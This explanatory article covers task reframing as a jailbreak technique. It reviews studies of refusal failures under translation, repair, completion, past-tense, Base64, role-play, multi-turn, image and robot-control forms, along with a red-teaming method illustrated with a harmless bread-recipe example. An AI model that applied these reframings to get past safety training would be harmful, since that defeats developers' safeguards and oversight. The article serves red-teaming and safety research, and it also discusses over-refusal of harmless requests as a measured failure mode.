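# Task reframing outside the safety-training distribution as a way of finding new jailbreaks of language models

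## What is task reframing, and what counts as a jailbreak?

Task reframing is a way of getting a language model to produce content that it refuses when a user asks for it directly. The user instead asks the model to translate, classify, repair or complete something in which that content appears. Red-teamers, the people and programs that attack an AI system with permission to find its failures before others do, use the technique to look for gaps in a model's safety training. An input that gets the refused content out of the model is a jailbreak. Jailbreaks have become harder to find, but users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

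Suppose a company tells its assistant to refuse requests for bread recipes. A user asks how to bake a sourdough loaf, and the assistant refuses. A reframed request would seek the same ingredients and steps as part of another task, such as translating a recipe or filling in the missing parts of one. Bread is a harmless stand-in for material that developers do restrict, such as instructions for weapons or fraud.

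### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of writing through the model and adjusts its internal connections so that it gets better at guessing the next token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI reports in its public summary of the training content for GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, that the text came to more than 10 trillion tokens in many languages and included web pages, reference works, technical documentation and source code. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it has no settled habit of answering questions and may well continue a question with more questions.

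Developers next train the model to follow instructions. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the steps in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, using OpenAI's early model InstructGPT as an example. First, people write a fairly small number of ideal answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare alternative answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, the main model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

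Safety training uses much the same methods to teach the model to decline or redirect harmful requests. For the bread assistant, a developer might gather several thousand requests for recipes, pair them with polite refusals and reward the model for refusing. The model learns to refuse from these examples, not from a rule written in its code, and the examples cover some kinds of request much better than others.

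A refusal is a response in which the model declines to give the content asked for. For years OpenAI trained its models to treat this as a binary choice, either complying in full or refusing outright. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that replaced it in GPT-5. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning each response to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

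r = h × s

A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however useful it is, and a curt refusal gets little, even though it is perfectly safe. A bread assistant with this training might explain that yeast makes dough rise but withhold the quantities and the oven temperature. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive responses, describes a similar shift in other recent research from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives.

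Safety training can also cause over-refusal, in which a model declines an acceptable request, often because it contains alarming words. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, give the example of a request for a cake shaped like a bomb. The bread assistant would over-refuse if it declined to say when the bakery opens. Developers test for both over-refusal and undesirable responses to harmful requests, and a model can do well on one test and worse on the other. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

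### What red-teamers do, and for whom

Red teaming began in military war games and spread to cybersecurity. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but less than a year later DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what was then the biggest AI red-teaming exercise.

A red-teamer writes prompts, reads the responses, and records each failure with its category and estimated severity. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer uses these records to strengthen its safeguards and to build automated tests for later models. In one case, red-teamers found a category of prompts that got past the defences of the image generator DALL-E against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Some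 of this work is automated. One program can generate the attacks and another can grade the responses, or people can write the first prompts by hand and have a model produce more like them.

Some red-teamers work in-house. Microsoft's team had attacked more than 100 of the company's products by the time it published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Others work for outside firms that developers hire, and *Organization Matters* (2025) includes interviews with people from such firms. Developers also bring in academics and specialists in fields such as biology or law, who can judge whether a response would really help somebody do harm. Members of the public take part in organised challenges, and *Reality Check* (2025) notes that these can go beyond questions and answers to tasks such as summarising and translating. This matters for task reframing because testers who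 only ask questions will not see how a model behaves when the same content appears in a translation task.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes using internal testers, external testers and automated attackers, along with regression tests, which replay earlier jailbreaks to check that they no longer work. Regression tests cover only jailbreaks that somebody has already found, so finding new kinds requires separate work.

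### Inside and outside the training distribution

A model's training distribution is the range of examples it learned from and how common each kind was. An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike those examples, which for text is a matter of degree. If the bread assistant's safety training consisted mostly of questions about how to bake different loaves, a new question about focaccia is close to the examples, even if the word "focaccia" never appeared in them. A request to put the jumbled lines of a recipe in order is much further away, even though the finished text would also be a recipe.

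Pretraining text is trillions of tokens long and includes tables, translations, corrected drafts and half-finished documents, so a pretrained model can usually handle the jumbled recipe. Its safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples, which may include nothing similar. NIST describes one class of jailbreak as inputs that fall outside the distribution of the safety training but within that of the training that gave the model its abilities. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) had already named this failure mismatched generalisation. They also described a second failure, competing objectives, in which the model's tendency to follow instructions works against refusing.

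Outsiders seldom know what a company's safety training contained, so researchers who call a request out-of-distribution are usually inferring this from the model's behaviour. Wei and colleagues concede that they could confirm their account only indirectly, because companies keep details of their commercial models secret.

### A formal definition

Wei and colleagues also supplied a definition of a jailbreak attack that is simple enough to apply by hand. It starts from a prompt P, which asks for something the developer has trained the model to avoid. The attacker submits a modified prompt P′ in the hope of getting an on-topic response to P. The attacker works through an ordinary chat interface, without sight of the model's internal weights or its training data, and cannot alter the developer's standing instructions or the record of the conversation. Trying again in the light of earlier replies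 is allowed. The response to P′ then falls into one of three classes:

- Refusal: the model declines to engage with the harmful content. The assistant says it cannot help with bread.
- On-topic compliance: the response contains the harmful content and answers P. The assistant gives instructions for a loaf.
- Unclear: anything else. The assistant misunderstands, or supplies a recipe for bread sauce.

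The researchers classify an outcome as unclear if, for example, the model explains how to make a bath bomb when the original request was for a bomb. They count a response as a refusal if it declines the harmful part of a request and carries out the harmless remainder. They judge compliance against P, regardless of what P′ asked for, so a model can complete the reframed task without being jailbroken. For example, if a user asks the bread assistant to label a text as "baking" or "gardening" and it answers "baking", it has completed the task without giving a recipe.

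Most of the results can fall into the unclear class. When Wei and colleagues gave Claude v1.3 harmful prompts written in a simple letter-substitution cipher, 91% of the outcomes were unclear and only 3% were compliance, most likely because the model could not read the cipher reliably. Counting every response other than a refusal as a success would have given a success rate of 94%.

The definition also requires that the model refuse P. To check this, the researchers submitted 32 unaltered prompts from the red-teaming work of OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4 complied with 3% of them and Claude v1.3 with none. Without such a check, a supposed jailbreak may be a question that the model would have answered anyway. The check also has to match the conditions of the attack, because developers can now vary what a model refuses from user to user. For example, OpenAI can make GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range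 of requests from accounts that it flags as potentially high-risk.

The scheme has two limits that matter for newer models. It ignores quality, so instructions for a loaf that would never rise count the same as a baker's own recipe. It also dates from a time when models either refused outright or complied fully. A safe completion that discusses flour and yeast in general terms, without refusing or giving a usable recipe, fits best under "unclear", although the developer would consider it a success.

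### Attack success rate

The usual summary of a red-teaming experiment is the attack success rate: the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, that a judge scores as having produced the refused content. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for set phrases, or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the notation. An attack turns each original prompt P into P′, the model L returns a response L(P′), and the judge J compares the response with P and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. With n harmful requests and one try at each, the rate is an average:

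attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(L(P′), P)

A success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests that are fulfilled. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) gives the share of attempts as the typical meaning. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates reflect the share of requests fulfilled, and that a study may count a request as fulfilled if any one of many attempts succeeds. If a red-teamer makes ten attempts at each of ten bread requests and gets exactly one recipe for each, the success rate is 10% of attempts and 100% of requests.

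Repetition alone can therefore produce a high success rate. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works one time in a hundred has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries. Trying several different attacks has a similar effect. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the best single method got Claude v1.3 to comply with 84% of the 32 prompts, but for each prompt, at least one of their methods worked.

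Developers sometimes publish the refusal rate instead. OpenAI reports that, on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. This is a large improvement, but it does not show how the model would respond to a kind of task that the set does not contain. Comparing success rates from different studies raises further difficulties.

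### Task reframing and its neighbours

Task reframing changes a request's task shape, which is the kind of work it asks for, as distinct from its subject. Several better-known techniques change something else.

Role-play changes who is supposed to be speaking, usually by asking the model to answer as a character who would not refuse. Disguising a request with a cipher, odd spelling or another language changes how it is written but not the task. Prompt injection, as NIST defines it, exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party. For example, text planted in a web page can override the instructions of the application's designer.

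They are not always easy to tell apart. For example, translation can disguise the words of a direct request, as when a user writes in Welsh to ask for a bread recipe, but a user who gives the assistant a Welsh recipe and asks for it in English has changed the task to translation.

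## Why does safety training miss requests in an unfamiliar form?

Much of the research on this question starts from the two failures that Wei and colleagues named in 2023, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Their hypothesis traces jailbreaks to how developers train models, so it predicts that new jailbreaks will keep appearing after developers fix the old ones.

### Competing objectives

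Training teaches a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a request that the chatbot can refuse only by breaking a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text implausibly. For example, a user might ask the bread assistant for a recipe and add style rules that exclude its usual polite refusal. Because the assistant has learned to follow such rules, it becomes less likely to produce the words that normally begin a refusal. Once it has started on the ingredients, its pretraining makes it more likely to continue, because recipes in ordinary text seldom break off with an apology.

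Wei and colleagues find the root of the conflict in the objective that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. In simplified form, training maximises

reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

The reward reflects people's preferences and is the part of the formula that can teach the model to refuse. The β term penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and the γ term rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. Safety therefore trades off against the other goals even during safety training. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model or more data would not remove this conflict.

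The researchers tested this explanation by reversing parts of their own attacks. One attack told GPT-4 to begin its response with an agreeable opening, and it complied with 22% of the 32 test requests. When they replaced that opening with a neutral greeting, it complied with 6%. Another attack restricted the words usually used to refuse and succeeded with 25% of the requests, while a version with the rules inverted succeeded with none. The content of the added instructions evidently mattered, because extra text alone had little effect.

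### Mismatched generalisation

In mismatched generalisation, the model understands a kind of request that its safety training did not cover, and responds as it would to a harmless request.

Safety data cover less than pretraining data partly because of how developers gather them. Pretraining text is varied without anyone planning it, because developers collect in bulk what people have already written. For each safety example, a person or a program has to produce a harmful request, decide how the model should respond and check the result. If the developer of the bread assistant wanted to cover 20 task shapes in 30 languages and 5 formats, there would be 3,000 combinations, even before varying the wording.

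*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) adds that safety datasets are generally in English, even when the model can handle other languages. Exact figures on safety data are rare for commercial models, but some small open projects publish them. For example, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that the safety training of a Brazilian-Portuguese model used 1,539 examples of refusals.

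Wei and colleagues illustrated the gap with Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Large models learn Base64 during pretraining, but few developers would think to include encoded requests in their safety training. In the most effective version of this attack, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 with 38%, although both had refused almost all of them in plain English. The attack failed on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not follow the encoded instructions. A more capable model can be easier to jailbreak this way because it understands more kinds of input. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they call safety-capability parity.

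One jailbreak can exploit both failures. If a user asks the bread assistant to fill in the gaps in a damaged recipe, its safety training may not have included that task, and it also tends to continue unfinished text in a plausible way. We can't tell from the attack's success alone how much each failure contributed.

### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on their curated set of 32 requests. These should have been difficult targets, because OpenAI and Anthropic had used such examples to inform safety training. The researchers then tried the three best methods on 317 more requests, which GPT-4 had generated and which both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked directly. They did not look at this larger set until they had finished collecting the data, and they labelled the responses by hand.

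The strongest single method, which combined simpler ones, got GPT-4 to comply with 94% of the curated requests and 93% of the held-out ones. The similar results suggest that the researchers had not simply tuned their attacks to the 32 curated requests. At least one of the three best methods worked on 96% of the held-out requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude v1.3.

The role-play results are more informative about the cause. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role-play, and Wei and colleagues report that every role-play attack on it failed, although their detailed results show a 9% success rate for one popular prompt that combined role-play with another device. On GPT-4, the most successful role-play attack worked for 75% of the curated requests. Yet at least one other method worked on Claude v1.3 for each of the 32 requests. Claude v1.3 also refused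 a harmless request phrased as role-play. It seems to have learned to refuse role-play itself, with little effect on how it handled the same subjects in other forms.

Developers have long since replaced the models in this experiment, so its success rates are now history.

### Changing the form and keeping the meaning

Many of the 2023 attacks changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025) tested a much smaller change, a change of tense, in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests from the public test set JailbreakBench as questions about the past. For the bread assistant, "How do I bake sourdough?" would become "How did people bake sourdough?" The researchers tried each request up to 20 times and counted it as fulfilled if any attempt produced an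 unsafe response. The table gives results with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

Repetition accounts for some of this, but GPT-4o already gave an unsafe response to 57% of the requests on the first attempt. The results also depended on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the figure for GPT-4o after 20 attempts was 65% instead of 88%.

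Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons why past-tense requests worked better than future-tense ones. Safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The second reason could hold even if the safety data had no gap. Changing the tense also changes the meaning a little, since somebody who asks how people used to bake may want history and not instructions. The comparison with the future tense is hard to check because the paper prints the past-tense rewriting instruction in place of the future-tense one, apparently through a copying error.

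They then tried to fix this by training GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and refusals of 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 2% of the mix, the success rate of the past-tense attack dropped from 74% to 24%, while the share of borderline but harmless requests that the model refused rose from 3% to 6%. At 5% refusals, the attack stopped working, but the model refused 22% of the borderline requests. Developers can evidently close this gap once they know about it, but the model then refuses more harmless requests.

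Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, tested a much wider range of ordinary wording. For each of the same 100 requests, they had language models write about 1,000 related, naturally worded questions, without asking for ones that would get past a refusal. GPT-4o refused all 100 original requests, but for 89 of them, at least one related question produced a harmful response.

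The 89% rate comes from trying 1,000 questions about each subject, of which an average of 36, or less than 4%, succeeded. When the researchers required 10 successes for each request, the rate fell to 68%, and when they required 100, it fell to 8%. GPT-4o's safety training therefore carried over to most of the new questions, but it missed at least one related question on nearly every subject. In a later talk, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli (2025) summed up the result as safety training generalising "partly, but not completely".

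Against GPT-4o, straightforward paraphrases of the original requests worked less well than the more varied questions. At least one paraphrase succeeded for 67% of the requests, but on average 22 in 1,000 paraphrases succeeded. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, paraphrases worked better than the more varied questions, succeeding 264 times in 1,000 compared with 123. GPT-3.5 Turbo also complied with 29% of the original requests. Addepalli and colleagues think newer models may have trained on the benchmark's own requests, which would explain why they resist those requests and close paraphrases of them.

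When the researchers gave GPT-4o a harmful answer, it would write questions to match. Its training to refuse harmful questions had not carried over to this reverse task. In the bread example, an assistant that refuses to give a recipe might read one and write the question it answers.

### A stricter test of form

The related questions in that study differ somewhat in content from the originals, and tense affects meaning too. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, set out to hold meaning constant. They consider pairs of inputs (x, x′) that mean the same and are equally harmful but differ in structure. A system is safe across a set of such pairs if, for every pair,

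safe response to x ⇒ safe response to x′

and the same holds in the other direction. Suppose a user asks the bread assistant for a sourdough recipe in one message, and another user spreads the same words over three messages. If the assistant refuses the single message and answers the three, it fails the test for that pair. The structural safety generalisation problem is the task of getting a model to pass for every reasonable kind of restructuring.

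Broomfield and colleagues built one dataset from 4,136 harmful instructions, each in six versions that varied the number of messages and the language or cipher required for the answer. They built another from 500 instructions, each in 13 versions, including plain text, text inside a single image and text spread over several images. They also proposed a guardrail that first rewrites an unusual input in plain English.

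On average, attacks spread over several messages succeeded only slightly more often (24.1%) than attacks in a single message (21.0%). The number of messages mattered more for individual requests. Of the attacks that succeeded on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread over several messages and 8.3% worked only in a single message. A model that resisted an attack in one structure therefore could not be relied on to resist it in the other.

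Images made a bigger difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful response to 1% of the plain-text requests and to 25% of the same requests when the text was spread over several ordinary images. Putting the text in one such image hardly worked. Gemini 1.5 Flash was somewhat more vulnerable to single images than to several, so no one structure was riskiest for every model. The scoring favored the attacker, because it counted any response with a harmfulness score above zero, in any run, as a success.

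This is the cleanest evidence that form alone can affect refusal, but it applies only partly to task reframing, which can also change the request itself. "Write me a bread recipe" and "translate this bread recipe" are different requests, even if both produce a recipe. A model could reasonably treat them differently, so unequal responses are not automatically a failure of structural safety.

### What newer models do

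All of the models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, and developers tend to fix attacks that become public. For example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that character strings other researchers had optimised to defeat refusals succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to requests phrased in the past tense.

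*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an OpenAI method that trains a model on the text of its safety rules and teaches it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI argues that a model trained only on labelled examples has to work out the rules for itself and may get them wrong. The company used the method for its o-series models and reported strong generalisation to safety scenarios outside the training distribution. The announcement does not explain how OpenAI chose those scenarios or how much they differed from the training data.

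The o1 models in the table belong to that series, and the past tense still worked on most requests, but their responses were often less useful to an attacker. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the models sometimes gave general information when the request called for a finished article or a detailed recipe. In successful cases, the reasoning summaries tended to show that the model had recognised the request might be harmful, then answered because the question was historical. This fits poorly with the idea that an unfamiliar form simply keeps the model from considering safety.

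In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI that uses the same approach. They combined familiar kinds of attack that had limited effect separately, and report that the success rate rose from 14.3% to 71.4%. These percentages represent one and five of seven categories of harm, with ten prompts in each, so the experiment was small. Shida and colleagues believe that the model had learned to handle each element separately but not the combination. They also propose that several demands at once overload its safety reasoning. They did not examine the training data. Their full combination did no better than the best pair of elements, which gives the overload theory little support.

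The most recent evidence comes from robot control. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, five tasks with a physical hazard, such as heating a pressurised can. They changed only whether the model answered in text or controlled a robot. In simulation, the models refused 73% of users' text requests but only 19% of the tasks when they controlled the robot from camera images. Six of the models also controlled a real robot from camera images and refused 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused all of the text requests but none of the real-robot trials.

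A model working from cameras may fail to recognise an object, so some of the drop in refusals could reflect poor vision. To check this, Sun and colleagues gave the models a list of the objects. When the models also had a description of the robot's situation and were asked for a written plan, they refused 172 of 210 requests across three of the tasks. When they had the same list but controlled the simulated robot, they refused none. The comparison is limited because each task had only one wording and controlling a robot demands more than writing a plan. Still, models from the second half of 2026 clearly show a large gap in refusals between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, with little or no adversarial prompting.

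### Is the explanation circular?

Companies keep their safety data private, so outside researchers can't check which forms of request it covers. When a model refuses a request in one form and complies in another, they often infer that the second form was out-of-distribution, then cite this as the reason it succeeded. Used this way, mismatched generalisation can't be falsified, because every jailbreak is taken as evidence of the gap that is supposed to explain it.

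Researchers disagree about which inputs count as out-of-distribution. Addepalli and colleagues call their questions in-distribution because the questions resemble ordinary pretraining text, but they attribute the failures to small shifts away from the safety data. Broomfield and colleagues found an opposite kind of failure, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of harmless requests in unusual image-based forms. As a possible explanation, they suggest that ciphers are probably more common in safety data than in pretraining data. A model could therefore comply with harmful requests in an unusual form if the safety data has few examples of that form, or refuse harmless ones if it has many. Nobody can predict which will happen without seeing those examples.

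It is also unclear how to measure the distance between a request and the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite research in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages, yet their own results show that it carried over poorly to the past tense, even though a past-tense question looks far more like the English original than a Welsh translation does. They suggest that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but differently in different tenses. This may be right, but to predict failures, researchers need to choose a measure of distance before they run the attack.

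The retraining experiment on tense is stronger evidence than a success rate because the researchers knew exactly what they had added. At the 2% setting, the attack became much weaker while over-refusal rose only slightly, so the model had not just become reluctant to answer everything. This shows that examples of a form can repair a failure on that form, but not that the original data lacked such examples. OpenAI might have trained the model on many past-tense questions about sensitive subjects and rewarded it for answering them, to reduce over-refusal of history questions. The attack would then have exploited something the model had learned, and the same remedy would still have worked.

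Much of this objection does not apply to Claude v1.3's resistance to role-play. Wei and colleagues had evidence from Anthropic's publications that the company had trained against harmful role-play, so they did not have to infer it from the refusals. They had no comparable record of what the training had left out.

### What would count as independent evidence

Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by using the training data to predict a failure before testing for it. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) did this for safeguard classifiers, the separate models that check inputs or outputs for harm. One public training set contained 10,651 refusals among the responses to harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". The paper predicted that classifiers would therefore learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety. The most susceptible classifier scored 37.7% on the paper's measure of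 sensitivity to such wording, compared with 0.7% for control wording. This result is informative because the prediction could have failed. However, the study concerns classifiers, not the chat models that do the refusing.

Jain and colleagues deliberately withheld some tasks from the safety training of small models. The models learned an artificial language in which every input combines a task with the material it applies to. The combination determined whether an input was unsafe, just as designing a bicycle is safe but designing a bomb is not. Each withheld task had an equivalent that did appear in safety training. Inputs using the withheld tasks were among the stronger attacks, and the successful ones produced internal activity resembling that of safe inputs. Because the experiment set which tasks were out-of-distribution, this didn't have to be inferred from the attacks' success, so the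 result supports mismatched generalisation without circularity. It also shows the failure for a change of task specifically. However, the setup was unrealistic, since the models learned from strings generated by a formal grammar and their only refusal was a single special token.

Studies of real models with documented data suggest that coverage only partly explains which requests safety training misses. Six training runs for *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* used the same 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helpful answers, but varied the share of general training data from 10% to 60%. Safety on held-out requests stayed high up to a 30% share and deteriorated from 40% onwards. A list of the forms in a safety dataset would therefore not be enough to predict what the finished model will refuse.

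A developer could also order its tests by their distance from known training examples. OpenAI has done this for beneficial traits, though not for refusals. It added a small share of examples of these traits to a realistic training mix, compared the resulting models with others given the same amount of training without them, and ran evaluations progressively further from the added data. It reported that the traits generalised broadly. An equivalent study of refusals would show whether they become steadily less frequent with distance or stop abruptly when the task changes.

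Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, offer a rival explanation in which thin coverage is not the main problem. They argue that the safe way to perform a task depends on the task in a more complicated way than the mere ability to perform it. Their measure of complication is the Lipschitz constant. If f gives the right behaviour for each task, the constant is the largest value, over all pairs of different tasks a and b, of

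‖f(a) − f(b)‖ / ‖a − b‖

A high value means that a small change in the task can require a large change in behaviour, which makes f harder to learn from a limited number of tasks. The bread assistant faces a similar problem. A question about the history of flatbread is close to a question about how to make it, and a model that can answer one can usually answer the other, but the correct safe behaviour is to answer the first and refuse the second.

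Slutzky and colleagues proved, for a simple problem of controlling a system under disturbance, that the constant can be arbitrarily higher with a safety requirement than without one. They then trained agents, including a Llama 3.2 model doing customer-relations tasks, to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The agents imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they imitated the safe teacher considerably less well than the other. Every training task had included safe behaviour, so the difference cannot be due to having fewer examples of safety than of ability. Safety in these experiments meant avoiding risky situations and coping with disturbances, so the result may not transfer to refusing harmful content.

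A direct comparison would help to separate the two explanations for task reframing. A developer could train two copies of the bread assistant with the same number of refusals, one using only direct questions and the other using examples spread over several task shapes, and then test both on a task shape that neither had seen. If narrow coverage is the main cause, the second copy should refuse much more reliably. If safe behaviour is inherently harder to generalise, the extra variety should help less, and both copies should still refuse less reliably than their ability to perform the new task would suggest.

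## How do red-teamers turn a refusal into a new kind of task?

Outside red-teamers cannot retrain a commercial model to measure the effect of its safety examples, but they can change the request and see whether the model still refuses. This is a controlled experiment if the content sought stays the same while the form of the task varies. The bread assistant refuses a direct request for a sourdough recipe, so the red-teamer tests whether it also refuses when the same recipe would result from a translation, a sorting job, a repair or the completion of a half-finished document.

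### What changes and what stays the same

Red-teamers keep the recipe fixed, along with the model version, its settings, the system prompt and the judge's scoring standard, and change the task. Most obviously, they can change the verb, so that the user asks the assistant to translate or correct something instead of explaining it. They can also change the apparent author by having the user paste in the recipe, so that somebody else seems to have written it, instead of asking a direct question that the assistant answers by writing it. They can change the output from instructions to a label, a list of corrections or a row in a table. Finally, they can make the recipe a by-product instead of what the user asks for, as when the assistant has to work out the right amount of water in order to say that the amount it was given is wrong.

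Reframing a request tends to change several of its features at once. A request to repair a recipe differs from a direct question in its verb, its apparent author and the form of its output, and it is usually longer. If the assistant refuses the question but carries out the repair, the red-teamer can't tell which feature made the difference. To find out, they can change one feature at a time or add a control that is just as long but lacks the feature, as Wei and colleagues did when they swapped an agreeable opening for a neutral greeting.

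Red-teamers' own categories don't match these features. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) sorted the methods that practitioners described into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. It classed translating a text as distraction and asking for database code as a change of language, although both change the task.

### Four task shapes

Red-teamers can supply a text and ask the model to transform it, for example by translating or summarizing it, instead of asking a question. Suppose a user gives the bread assistant a sourdough recipe in Welsh and asks for it in English. The assistant learned to refuse from examples of people asking how to bake, but this user already has a recipe and asks only for a translation. If the refusal depends on the form of the question, this request won't trigger it.

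The user asks the assistant to classify material instead of creating it, for example to say whether a text describes bread or cake. The safety examples paired refusals with requests to write a recipe, but here the assistant only has to produce a label. The recipe can appear only if the assistant justifies its label at length.

A red-teamer can ask the model to debug instructions instead of writing them. The user presents something faulty, such as a recipe that produces a flat loaf, and asks what is wrong with it. Unlike the people in the safety examples, who had no instructions and wanted some, this user seems to have them already, and the response looks more like editing than teaching. But a single correction to the yeast may give the user the only information they were missing.

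In **structure completion**, the user supplies a partly finished document, such as a table with headings for ingredients, quantities and oven temperature, and the assistant fills in the rest. The prompt may contain no question like those the assistant was trained to refuse, because the gaps in the table determine what the response will contain. Competing objectives may also contribute to the failure, as with the damaged recipe described earlier.

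A model that had learned to refuse requests about the subject, whatever their form, would withhold the recipe in all four cases, but how often real models do so has to be measured.

The reframed tasks also differ in how much the model has to know. A model translating a recipe needs no knowledge of baking, because the user has provided the whole recipe, but a model filling in an empty table has to supply almost all of it. Both responses could contain the same recipe word for word, but the translation would show only that the model could read the original language, not that it had revealed anything.

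### From an anecdote to a finding

A screenshot of the bread assistant giving a recipe proves little by itself, because the assistant might have answered the plain question too, or the recipe might be useless. If the assistant is free to discuss soup, the red-teamer can compare four requests.

| Request | Result that supports a finding | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about soup | The assistant answers | It refuses cookery in general |
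| Direct question about bread | The assistant refuses | The recipe was never off limits, or no longer is |
| Reframed task about soup | The assistant does the task correctly | It cannot do the task, or refuses such tasks whatever the subject |
| Reframed task about bread | The assistant gives the recipe | The refusal carries over to the new task |

Red-teamers need to send the direct request and the reframed one to the same model at about the same time. Developers update their models without much notice, and some red-teamers told Inie and colleagues that methods had stopped working from one week to the next. For this reason, Wei and colleagues collected all the responses from each model within six days. They also turned off the random variation in the models' wording, then checked that their best attacks still worked with it on. Without a precaution like this, a model that refuses at random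 half the time will eventually refuse a direct request and comply with the reframed version, even if the reframing made no difference.

The soup task is a harmless version of the harmful task, with the same work applied to a subject that the model may discuss. It helps show whether a model fails the harmful task because of safety training or because it lacks the ability. Wei and colleagues ran their attacks on a harmless request as well as on the harmful ones, and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed the harmless request when it was in Base64. Its low rate of compliance with harmful Base64 requests was therefore not evidence of good safety training. If a model refuses the harmless version, it has learned to avoid that kind of task, as Claude v1.3 had with role-play.

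Next, the red-teamer has to check that the model has produced the content it earlier refused to give. For a translation or a repair, this means judging only what the response added to the user's input. This is often hard. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. Some described responses that opened with a refusal but then supplied the harmful content, or that were only partly harmful. One pointed out that a model may answer a question about bombs with fictional instructions that pose no danger, and said that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem". Another said that judging instructions for making poison gas takes a professional. None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

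Comparing the response with the original request can matter a great deal. In 2026 the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic responded that it had received no report of a concerning narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and that some of the reported responses were entirely benign. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it raised the right kind of objection, and a red-teamer who has made this comparison can answer it.

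Finally, the result should repeat. If the bread assistant provides a sourdough recipe in translation, the red-teamer should try rye and focaccia, and then other models. People interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reported techniques that worked on one model and failed on another, or worked once and never again. A result that doesn't repeat may still matter to the developer of that one model, but it is weak evidence about translation as a task shape.

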